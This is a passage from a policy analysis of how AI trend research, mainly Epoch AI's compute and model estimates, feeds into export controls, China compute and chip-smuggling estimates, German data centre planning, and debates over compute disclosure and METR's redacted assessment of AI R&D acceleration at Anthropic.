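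Unlike the domestic thresholds, this one could move without new legislation. It depended on the most capable published open model, as judged by an average of widely used benchmarks. A closed model needed no licence if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take to match that open model. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 could be exported without a licence. Someone would have to keep ranking the open models and estimating how much compute it takes to match them.

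The gap between open and closed models therefore determined how long the licence requirement would last. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Epoch estimated in 2024 that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. On that estimate, a new frontier model would have needed an export licence for between five months and almost two years. By August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The two estimates cover different abilities, so they don't establish a trend. But with a gap of four months, a licence requirement would protect little. A Chinese company could also have ended the requirement for an American model by publishing a good enough model of its own.

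The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites government sources for the dangers of advanced AI, beginning with the intelligence community's 2024 threat assessment and a Homeland Security report on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The bureau presented its use of training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance, and its forecast of cluster sizes, as its own determinations. On the gap between open and closed models, the document contains only the general statement that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, which anyone who followed benchmark results could have written.

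The Framework is the clearest case so far of a rule whose design depended on trend data. Setting a cap one generation behind the frontier required a forecast of the frontier, and applying the moving threshold for weights required comparing open and closed models. The evidence that the data came from Epoch is much weaker, because officials had access to company briefings and intelligence, and the growth rate they chose for clusters wasn't one of Epoch's headline numbers.

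### What replaced it

The Framework never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, told enforcement staff to ignore it and promised a replacement. The quotas may still have had one effect. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* connects the surge partly to buyers stocking up before the rule applied. (Smuggling to China was the other suspicion.)

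When the bureau rescinded the rule, it also issued guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend processors could itself violate US export rules, because their makers had probably used American software or equipment, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

Sales to China fall under older controls from October 2022, which the bureau tightened a year later. In January 2026 the bureau loosened them for chips about as powerful as NVIDIA's H200, but not for NVIDIA's faster Blackwell chips. It began considering applications for the H200-level chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. It also limited each product's shipments to China to half of what the seller ships to American customers. Sellers can check this limit against their own order books, so it requires no forecast.

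According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these exports would amount to three million H100-equivalents. The market research firm IDC has projected that China's total AI computing capacity will reach the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s by 2028. One year of exports on that scale would exceed that entire projected capacity.

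### Measuring whether the controls work

In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had arrived in the United States and about 10% in China. The figures come from a new dataset on chip imports, so they show where chips arrived, not necessarily where they are now or who uses them. If a smuggler declares a server in Malaysia and moves it to Shenzhen, the records still list it in Malaysia unless an analyst corrects for the diversion.

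A year earlier, *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cited Epoch estimates of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China. Those figures describe capacity at a point in time, while the newer ones describe where chips have gone since 2022, so the difference does not mean that China's share fell by a third in a year. Tao also gives an official Chinese total of 788 exaFLOP per second for June 2025, equal to roughly 800,000 H100s. All of these sources put China far behind, with ratios of US to Chinese compute from about five to one to seven to one. RAND's estimate for high-performance clusters, also cited by Tao, goes as high as ten to one.

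Whether a seven-to-one ratio means the controls are working depends on their purpose. In the spring of 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year while the United States kept a large lead in total compute. A government trying to limit how widely China can deploy AI would find the compute gap encouraging, but if its aim is to keep China from building a very capable model at all, it would look at the models, where the American lead is much smaller.

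#### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Analysts can check the national totals more easily by studying single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch uses a model to estimate power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It then converts power to compute using company disclosures and data on the efficiency and supply of Huawei's Ascend chips.

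The power estimate has a firmer basis than the compute estimate, because satellite images show cooling units but not which chips are inside the building or whether the racks are full. The compute estimate also uses chip supply as an input, so Huawei's chip shortage partly determines it, and anyone who uses Horinger as independent evidence of the shortage risks counting it twice. Epoch projects that by early 2028 the site's power will roughly double, to 351 megawatts, while its compute will grow by about three quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

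#### Smuggling through Malaysia

Epoch's smuggling estimate compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for the same trade. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. The servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, within the range for AI servers. At those prices, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 21,000 to 40,000 servers.

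Smuggling could explain why China reports more of these goods arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia reports sending to China. The offence is against American export law, so the seller in Malaysia has more reason to hide the shipment than the buyer in China. But customs records from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons. Importers usually record where a product was made, while exporters usually record where they sent it, so China can count a Malaysian server shipped through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia counts it as an export to Hong Kong. Epoch says the pattern is consistent with known smuggling cases but does not prove diversion.

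Investigators who trace individual shipments find much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of Epoch's gap. This is a minimum because it covers only shipments that left a readable paper trail. In March 2026, however, prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Epoch's Malaysian gap may already include some of those servers, so adding the two sums could count them twice.

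#### Rented compute

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, researchers have a reasonable idea of how much physical compute China makes and buys, but nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much it rents. US rules set no caps on remote use of chips, including NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The 10% figure could therefore greatly understate the compute available to Chinese developers.

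#### Whether officials used the estimates

American officials acted on Malaysia well before Epoch published its estimate. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of NVIDIA chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). Epoch's figure appeared about 18 months later, and seven months after the Supermicro arrest. Prosecutors also need to show who sent which servers to whom, which a gap between two countries' trade totals can't establish. The estimate could be more useful to officials deciding where to send inspectors, or to legislators voting on an enforcement budget.

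The import dataset and the Horinger study date from November 2026, so it is too early to expect a rule based on either, but there is demand for such figures. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, analysts who had made their own estimate with Epoch's H100-equivalent method hoped that the US government "secretly maintains a credible estimate." If it does, the public work is partly redundant for American officials, but still useful to legislators and allied governments without access to the secret estimate.

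### The objection that controls help Chinese chipmakers

All of this counts in favour of trend research only if export controls are a good idea. Critics argue that the controls have sped up the growth of China's chip industry, so helping officials enforce them may do harm.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that Chinese developers have preferred Western chips because the software for domestic ones is full of bugs and poorly documented. The argument is that developers who can't buy from NVIDIA have to buy and use Huawei's chips and report the bugs, which gives Huawei the revenue and experience it lacked. NVIDIA sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. Soon afterwards, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive claimed that domestic chip firms had largely overcome the US restrictions.

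After the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its October 2023 rule, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised it against restricting Chinese access to cloud computing. CSET expected that such a restriction would accelerate China's self-sufficiency and that the United States would lose its view of Chinese AI development. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), extended the argument to third countries, whose governments might turn to Chinese open models, and eventually to a separate set of Chinese technology, if they couldn't get enough American chips and models.

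Defenders of the controls reply that Huawei is too far behind for this to matter soon. Epoch AI focuses on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It estimates that in 2028 NVIDIA will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would give NVIDIA about 100 times Huawei's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would match NVIDIA's supply but still produce only a ninth as much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations, using production figures, calculates that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of NVIDIA's output.

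These numbers are evidence against the claim that Huawei has caught up, but not against the claim that the controls helped it. Testing the second claim would require knowing how much Huawei would be producing if Chinese companies had always been free to buy NVIDIA's best chips. Huawei could be at 1% of NVIDIA's output and still be years ahead of where it would have been without the controls.

The objection is also much stronger against some controls than others. Limits on finished chips create demand for Huawei's products, while limits on memory and chipmaking equipment restrict what Huawei can supply and contributed to the memory shortage in Epoch's analysis. The United States could in principle keep the limits on equipment and sell China more finished chips, which would take customers from Huawei. But those sales would also cause a large and immediate increase in China's computing power,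 as the example of the three million H200s shows. Officials can't judge that tradeoff without estimates of what Huawei can produce and how much compute China already has, so the figures would be useful even to someone who wanted to relax the controls.

The long-term effect of export controls will take years to see. Epoch expects Huawei's disadvantage in memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, even as NVIDIA pulls further ahead in performance per chip. Huawei is trying to improve performance mainly by stacking layers of circuits, and Epoch doesn't expect the first Ascend chip built that way until 2030.

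## Whether forecasts help governments prepare

Policy preparation means the decisions a government makes before a capability or a cost arrives. For example, a regulator might hire staff to evaluate models that don't exist yet, a grid operator might plan power lines for unbuilt data centres, a science ministry might order a supercomputer, or a parliament might pass a law that will only affect later systems. Officials setting thresholds and export controls need figures about the present as well as the future, but when preparing, they often have to rely mainly on forecasts.

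### What a forecast is worth

A forecast is useful to a decision-maker only if at least one of its possible results would change the decision. Economists call the expected gain from a forecast its value of information.

Suppose that a regulator must decide this year whether to hire a team of evaluators for €6 million. It thinks there is a 30% chance that a surge of new models will arrive within two years. If the surge comes and the team isn't there, the backlog will cost €12 million. Without a forecast, the expected cost of waiting is

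0.3 × €12 million = €3.6 million

which is less than €6 million, so the regulator should wait. With a forecast that was always right, it would hire only when a surge was coming, at an expected cost of 0.3 × €6 million, or €1.8 million. The perfect forecast therefore saves €1.8 million.

Now suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not a surge is coming. It will predict a surge in 38% of cases (24% real and 14% false alarms), and the regulator will hire in all of them. In another 6% of cases it will miss a real surge. The expected cost is 0.38 × €6 million + 0.06 × €12 million, or €3 million.

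| Forecast | Expected cost | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | €3.6 million | |
| Right 70% of the time | €3.6 million | nothing |
| Right 80% of the time | €3.0 million | €0.6 million |
| Always right | €1.8 million | €1.8 million |

The regulator gains nothing by following the 70% forecast. Even when it predicts a surge, the chance of one rises only to 50%, and at that point hiring and waiting cost the same.

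Higher stakes can also make a forecast worthless. If a surge would cost an unprepared regulator €100 million, the regulator should hire whether or not a forecast with 80% accuracy predicts a surge. After a prediction of no surge, the chance of one would still be nearly 10%, so the expected cost of waiting would be €9.7 million, more than the cost of hiring.

### Clients, briefings and citations

Some agencies have paid for Epoch AI's advice. Its *Funders* page lists consultations for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024/25 and technical consultations for the EU AI Office in 2026. Its impact report for 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026) also mentions consultations with the AI Office in 2025 and with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. The institute is part of the science department, so the two British entries may describe the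 same work.

These contracts are better evidence than a footnote, because an agency that pays for an answer presumably means to use it. But Epoch doesn't say what the agencies asked or what they did with the answers. It prefers to publish commissioned work but makes exceptions for some government consultations on sensitive topics, which could be the most influential ones. The contracts may have led to calibration or even design, but there is no public evidence of either.

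Epoch does give an example of the kind of advice it offers. It might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would cover and point out that keeping the number small means raising the threshold. (As an organisation it makes no policy recommendations, although its director co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study that made several.)

Epoch's data would also have been useful to the British science department in planning public computing. How much compute a country should buy depends partly on how fast the frontier is moving and how quickly chips lose their value. In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the department extended the life of the Archer2 supercomputer in Edinburgh to November 2026, and the government promised a long-term strategy for public computing. No published evidence connects Epoch's consultations with those plans.

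Epoch's staff also briefed members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference in 2025, and separately briefed congressional staff and the UK's AI directorate. These briefings show that Epoch has access to lawmakers, but they aren't yet evidence that any policy even cites its research. Epoch doesn't link them to any bill, and the United States still has no federal compute threshold.

The Federal Reserve's use of Epoch's data is easy to grade because its economists publish their notes. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) compares countries' readiness for AI. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) added up the capacity of the AI supercomputers in Epoch's records, including those planned up to 2030, and warned that the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of existing global capacity. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Allen, Soto and Thieu, 2026) collects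 public indicators to help researchers and policymakers follow AI's economic effects. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) published a chart of falling chip costs that also uses Epoch's data. All of these uses count as citation, because the notes describe the economy to people who set interest rates but don't link any decision to Epoch's figures.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is closer to planning decisions, because governments use its electricity forecasts. Its 2025 report on energy and AI, which Epoch lists among its notable citations, predicted that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030. A year later, IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put the figure at 950 TWh. A planner who had relied on the first forecast had no reason to change plans after the second. The update was still worth making, because nobody knew in advance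 that the figure would barely change. But the citation doesn't show that Epoch's data affected the agency's forecast, so this example, too, shows only that Epoch's work was cited.

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. It comes with an extended summary for policymakers, according to APO, an Australian library of policy research. The report is not a policy decision, so any trend data in it is only cited unless a government acts on it.

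Most of the testimony that the research is useful comes from Epoch's own survey of its audience. Epoch printed ten responses in its impact report, none from a government official. One is from Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, Epoch's largest donor, and another is from a researcher at Google DeepMind, which has commissioned work from Epoch. Several others are from policy researchers who say they cite Epoch often. Their claim is believable, but Epoch chose which responses to print, and people who found the research useless had little reason to answer the survey.

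One of the ten describes how the data reached a government. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, said that KIRA had "relied heavily" on Epoch's database of computing clusters for a report on German compute strategy, which then informed conversations with senior policymakers. The German government has since published its strategy, so one can check whether it uses the figures.

### The German data centre strategy

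In October 2025, Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera (2025), in *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, used Epoch's data to argue that Germany had less than 2% of the world's AI compute and would fall further behind. A planned "gigafactory" with 100,000 chips, which some Germans criticised as too big, would be at least 50 times smaller than the largest clusters announced elsewhere. The three authors set out what Germany would need by the end of 2028 under three levels of ambition:

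| Aim | H100-equivalents | Power for computers |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in some areas | 850,000 | 0.8 GW |
| Use AI in all areas | 3.4 million | 3.4 GW |
| Also train leading models in Germany | 6 million | 5.9 GW |

KIRA submitted a study to the digital ministry's public consultation on Germany's data centre strategy, according to KIRA's entry, *Ausbau von KI-Rechenkapazität* (2026), in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister). The resulting strategy, the federal government's *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026), was published in March 2026 and aims to at least double the country's data centre capacity by 2030 and to at least quadruple its capacity for AI.

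The strategy cites KIRA's figures, so its drafters knew of the study, but they seem to have misread it slightly. They present the range from 0.8 to 5.9 GW as growth that KIRA expects, whereas KIRA had calculated what each aim would require. The strategy's list of sources doesn't include Epoch.

The fourfold target matches a forecast that the Borderstep Institute made for the German digital industry association Bitkom. Borderstep estimated that AI and other high-performance computing used about 500 MW of German data centre capacity in 2025 and would use about 2 GW by 2030. The government called Borderstep's estimate of current capacity the most comprehensive and therefore the most reliable. If officials based their target on Borderstep's forecast, this is calibration, but it came from Borderstep's work rather than Epoch's. It would also be an odd target, since Borderstep already expected Germany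 to reach it.

Growth at a constant percentage rate from 0.5 GW in 2025 to 2 GW in 2030 would give about 1.15 GW at the end of 2028. That is more than the amount required for KIRA's lowest level of ambition and about a third of the amount required for its middle level. The number officials chose gives little sign that KIRA's study and the Epoch comparisons in it made them more ambitious.

There was also a good reason not to start from a list of known clusters. A German expert commission found only about 26,000 publicly documented H100-equivalents in large German data centres for 2025, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. KIRA's figures imply about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so the documented chips would need roughly 26 MW. Borderstep's estimate is almost 20 times that. Some of the difference must come from older, less efficient hardware, and Borderstep also counts supercomputers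 not used for AI. Even so, a public list that misses most of a country's computers is useless for estimating how much power they need, though it can still be good for comparing countries if it misses about the same share in each.

Estimates of the starting point also differed. The consultancy Deloitte put the capacity of German data centres that could run AI at 1.6 GW in 2025, more than three times Borderstep's figure. Quadrupling that would mean reaching 6.4 GW, so the choice of baseline matters more here than any plausible error in the growth rate.

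### The objection that dates rarely change decisions

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that most new forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive should not change a sound policy. She thinks the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close for at least two years. She wants an indefinite pause on developing frontier models, and she sees the case for it as the same whether the danger is two years away or ten. She considers a plan that changes with every new forecast too fragile.

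She also thinks forecasts do harm. People treat the median date as a deadline and abandon projects that would have been most useful a few years later. Newcomers panic or quibble with the model instead of facing the evidence.

If being unprepared would do enough harm, a regulator is right to act whatever the forecast, and further forecasting has no value for that decision. *Beyond the AI Hype*, written for EU policymakers by the think tank CFG, concludes that transformative effects could come within years and that today's policy decisions are therefore disproportionately important. An official who believes this has a reason to hurry but still doesn't know what to do differently if those effects arrive in 2029 instead of 2032.

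One reply is that most people in power don't share Elmore's view of the risk, and that a forecast backed by data can turn their vague worry into a problem to address this year. Elmore answers that the existing evidence is enough to teach the public, and that politicians will follow once voters care. The two sides disagree about who needs persuading, and the evidence on Epoch doesn't settle it. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, who also responded to Epoch's survey, says that all camps in Washington trust Epoch's work, but they could trust it without changing how they vote.

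Most government decisions are about amounts and dates. A finance ministry that funds evaluators has to pay for a specific number of them, such as 36 or 100, starting in a particular year, so it needs a forecast of their caseload.

Electricity planning depends on dates even more. In July 2026, the German government told members of parliament that its grid plans already allow for growth in data centres (Bundesregierung, *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität*, 2026). Data centres and smaller installations used about 21 TWh in 2025. A study for the economics ministry forecast 31 TWh in 2030 and 80 TWh in 2045, and the draft grid plan assumes 78 to 116 TWh for 2037 and 2045. A grid operator that expects 116 TWh will plan more lines and substations than one that expects 78. If the operator's forecast is wrong, either data centres wait for connections or other customers pay for unused equipment.

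The draft plan takes its range from a survey of the connections that large customers say they want. These customers have good reasons to ask early and to ask for too much. The German strategy says that grid operators already have requests for hundreds of gigawatts of connections for batteries alone, and it proposes reserving capacity according to how far each project has progressed. Independent estimates of chip supply could help officials judge data centres' requests, because a data centre can't use power for chips that won't be made. The German plans don't yet show officials using trend research this way.

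Legal triggers also require figures, including the one in Elmore's own proposal to pause frontier development. A law imposing that pause has to define the frontier, and the obvious way is to set a limit on training compute. Its drafters would need the same figures as for any other compute threshold, but they would not need to know the year in which AI becomes dangerous.

Her objection is therefore strong against forecasts of a date for transformative AI and much weaker against forecasts of compute, power and the number of models. Epoch works on both. In his response to the survey, Muehlhauser says that the date of transformative AI is a key question for Coefficient Giving's AI grants, and that Epoch's reports often supply the values for the foundation's own estimates. The foundation's budget thus depends on such dates, but no finance ministry is known to have made a comparable statement.

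### Whether governments could do the research themselves

Any large government could afford to do work like Epoch's, which took $5 million and 21 full-time staff in 2025. If governments can produce the same figures, outside research is useful only for what it adds to their own.

The best test of whether forecasts help governments prepare is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government published in December 2025. Until then, the institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full report combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour in late 2023, and over 40% by mid-2025. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete in half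 of attempts was doubling roughly every eight months.

An outside group such as Epoch would struggle to reproduce the institute's work on trends like these from public information. The institute sometimes tests models before their release, or with safeguards that differ from the public version's. It also writes its own tests on subjects such as viruses and hacking, and keeps the most dangerous details secret.

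But the institute used outside methods and data for several of its comparisons. It measured the length of cyber tasks with a method developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months is based on data from METR and Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. When it studied whether larger models are better at changing people's political views, it used Epoch's estimates of training compute for the proprietary models because it didn't know the true figures.

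This last example is the best evidence in the British record for the value of trend research. The institute found that persuasiveness rises with scale. It had privileged access to the proprietary models but still needed outside estimates of how much compute had gone into them to place them on its chart. Those estimates may have been poor, since Epoch's least certain ones can be wrong by a factor of 30, which would move a model a long way along the chart. The institute also used them only to draw a scientific conclusion, and no rule followed from it.

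The European Commission is better placed to collect such figures because providers already have to report them for models above its threshold. After a few years, it could build its own data series for those models. It would still know little about models that companies never offer in Europe, or about who owns the world's chips.

Governments also seem reluctant to forecast in this area. The institute warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast", although it plans regular editions. It also doesn't name the models or companies behind its results. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the report will inform policy decisions but doesn't specify any. Officials can learn from the report that cyber skills double every eight months, but they must extrapolate from that themselves. Central banks and energy agencies regularly publish forecasts, so the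 reluctance isn't inherent to government. It may fade as the institute gets used to publishing.

A government may know little even about data centres on its own territory. In July 2026, the German government told parliament that it had no complete list of data centres planned or under construction, largely because they are private investments. Companies have told it about some projects in confidence. It measures progress towards its targets by the power supply of the computers, which it calls the internationally accepted measure of computing capacity.

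Power is a rough guide to compute, however. Epoch's estimates for Huawei's data centre at Horinger imply about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, around twice KIRA's figure for Germany, so a gigawatt can supply very different amounts of compute depending on the chips. Germany could quadruple its AI power supply and get much more than four times the compute if operators install newer chips. The government plans to check the targets numerically for the first time at the end of the current parliamentary term. Until then, anyone who wants to know whether the new capacity contains modern AI chips will need another way to count them.

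## Whether the figures have to be public

A government can order companies to disclose what is in their data centres and how much compute they use for training, which a satellite analyst cannot do. Published estimates therefore help only if officials need figures they can't get this way, or if someone other than those officials needs to see the figures. Defenders of trend research often argue from regulators' need for data to the case for publishing it without saying whether either condition holds.

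### What companies must report, and to whom

Of the laws that use compute thresholds, the EU's AI Act goes furthest in requiring companies to report their training compute. A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes the model's training compute, and must give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk. If a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without being asked. Officials must protect any trade secrets in the information they receive.

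The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, but the list need not give their compute. A model's presence on the list suggests that its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP, but the figure could be 1.1 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26. Providers must tell companies that build on their models the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens, and the usual formula for compute needs both. A company may therefore still need an outside estimate to know whether its modification exceeds a third of the original model's compute.

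California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a short report on each new frontier model, but neither has to include training compute. A developer must know whether a model is above 10^26 operations, but it doesn't have to tell anyone by how much. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the developer's risk assessments, which the law exempts from public records requests. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires published safety protocols and incident reports. The reports required by Executive Order 14110, since revoked, went only to the federal government.

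A report that a regulator compels is far more precise than an outside estimate. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP should be reported as between 7 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26. When Epoch gives an estimate of 10^26 its lowest confidence grade, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. A regulator can also fine a company that gives a false answer, and the company has less reason to resist reporting because its rivals and investors never see the number.

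Officials could answer many public questions from confidential files. The Commission could publish how many models fall into each tenfold range of training compute without naming any of them, which is most of what a legislature needs to choose a threshold. It could also release each figure after a year. Because frontier compute is growing fivefold a year, rivals would learn only about a run one fifth the size of the current largest. Researchers would still have the whole trend except the most recent year of data. The AI Act does not require the Commission to do either.

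The argument for publishing the figures is that otherwise only a few people inside AI companies and a small European Commission office in Brussels would have them. If companies report only in confidence, the office can check them, but no one outside can check its work. In the spring of 2026, journalists and member states could argue about whether the 10^25 threshold was out of date because outsiders had published counts and forecasts of the models above it. If the Commission had held the only count, no one else could have judged whether it should have acted.

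Most governments also have no power over the leading developers, and even those with privileged access may still lack some figures. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had to use Epoch's estimates in its study of persuasion.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) points out that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but stand to gain much less than company employees from moving fast. She expects that the industry would accept less risk for the sake of speed if such people were involved. Her subject is evidence about losing control of AI systems, of which compute is only a small part, but the reasoning also applies to compute figures, because an employee who knows the compute of the next model usually also owns shares in the company training it.

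### How little outsiders can see

In *AI leaders say they want transparency* (7 December 2026), Hannah Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Daniel Bachler of Our World in Data call for a law that would make AI companies publish the training compute of their models. They point out that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised openness that September. They say the companies could keep this promise at once, because the compute figures already exist, while a public system for reporting security incidents would take time to build.

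Ritchie (2026) writes in her newsletter article *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies have to know the numbers "for regulatory reporting". She doesn't name a law, but the AI Act fits the description.

Most of the points on Our World in Data's chart are Epoch's indirect estimates, and the article warns that these can be off by a factor of 30 or more. That is the error range for the estimates Epoch grades as speculative, so the warning overstates the error in the rest. Missing estimates are a bigger problem than inaccurate ones. Half of the models have no estimate, and according to Ritchie most of those are frontier models. Companies had not reported the compute of any of the leading models on her timeline, and almost every model from the past year lacked even a crude outside estimate.

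An estimated trend can stay accurate despite large errors in single records, but not if the largest training runs are consistently missing from the data. The largest run in Epoch's records, Grok 4, dates from July 2025. If frontier compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run by December 2026 would be almost ten times bigger, at around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. If growth has slowed, the true figure could be much lower. Anyone who wanted to set a threshold at one tenth of the frontier would not know what number to use.

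Counts of models may also be too low. Our World in Data warns that Epoch's list of compute-intensive models may have missed proprietary and secret ones. A published count of models above a threshold is therefore a minimum, and the shortfall grows as more companies stop disclosing.

Fewer AI developers seem to be publishing their compute figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The two averages are only loosely comparable, because the 2025 index added new questions and covered some secretive companies for the first time, such as xAI, which scored 14.

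AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave the index a training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and no figure in 2025. A run of that size is 6% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so a frontier developer could probably have learned little from the figure. Companies evidently withhold compute figures out of habit or caution as well as to protect valuable secrets. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to reverse this secrecy for several of the most opaque subjects.

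### Compute or better methods

AI models improve because developers use more compute and because they find better methods, which Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler call "know-how". Anyone can observe the combined effect by testing the models. Training compute figures matter to outsiders partly because they are needed to separate the two causes.

Suppose that a company's new model performs as well as last year's methods would have done with 100 times the compute of the previous model. If the company really used 50 times as much compute, better methods contributed only a factor of 2. If it used 5 times as much, they contributed a factor of 20. The two cases look identical on a benchmark, but they imply different futures:

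| Growth in compute | Contribution of better methods | Time until compute can grow as much again, at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 2 times | 2.4 years |
| 5 times | 20 times | 1 year |

A company that depends on the fiftyfold increase has to wait for chip factories, power stations and grid connections, which governments can observe in advance. A company that improves mainly through better methods faces far fewer physical limits, and export controls and thresholds restrain it less. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction is too imprecise to distinguish 5 from 50.

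The article compares this with the early Industrial Revolution, when output could rise because people worked longer hours or because machines let each worker produce more. Growth from longer hours was limited by the 24 hours in a day, so an observer who knew the cause of the growth would have had a better idea of how far it could go.

An exact total would narrow the answer but not settle it. Some methods only improve results in large runs, so the gain depends on both the method and the compute. Researchers also use compute on the many experiments needed to find better methods, and the Commission's definition of training compute leaves out failed experiments. A company could therefore report modest totals for its finished models while using most of its chips to search for better methods.

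Definitions are a smaller obstacle. Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's newsletter, objected that companies would count FLOP differently, so the figures would not be comparable. But the Commission's guidelines already contain a common definition, which providers have to follow for their reports in Europe.

If a company discloses that it got a hundredfold improvement from only five times the compute, its competitors learn that a twentyfold gain from better methods is possible, though not how to achieve it. The figure is useful to the public for the same reason, so the company can't inform the public without also informing its competitors.

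### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic faced a harder version of this choice in autumn 2026, when it let METR investigate how much AI was accelerating its research. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR interviewed staff and saw internal metrics on each stage of training, the compute used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

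METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Within that range, a year of progress at the old rate would take between four and about nine months. METR also judged that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

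Readers of the public version have little basis for judging which end is more likely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other AI developers.

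METR had negotiated some protection for its readers. It could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it could share its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the loss worse. If the evidence had been clear, an honest summary would have been nearly as good. When experts can reasonably disagree about what they have seen, a reader needs either the evidence or a second expert with the same access. This is Cotra's other reason for openness, that outsiders can judge an evaluator only if they can see what the evaluator relied on. Otherwise, a company could hire a lenient evaluator and nobody would notice.

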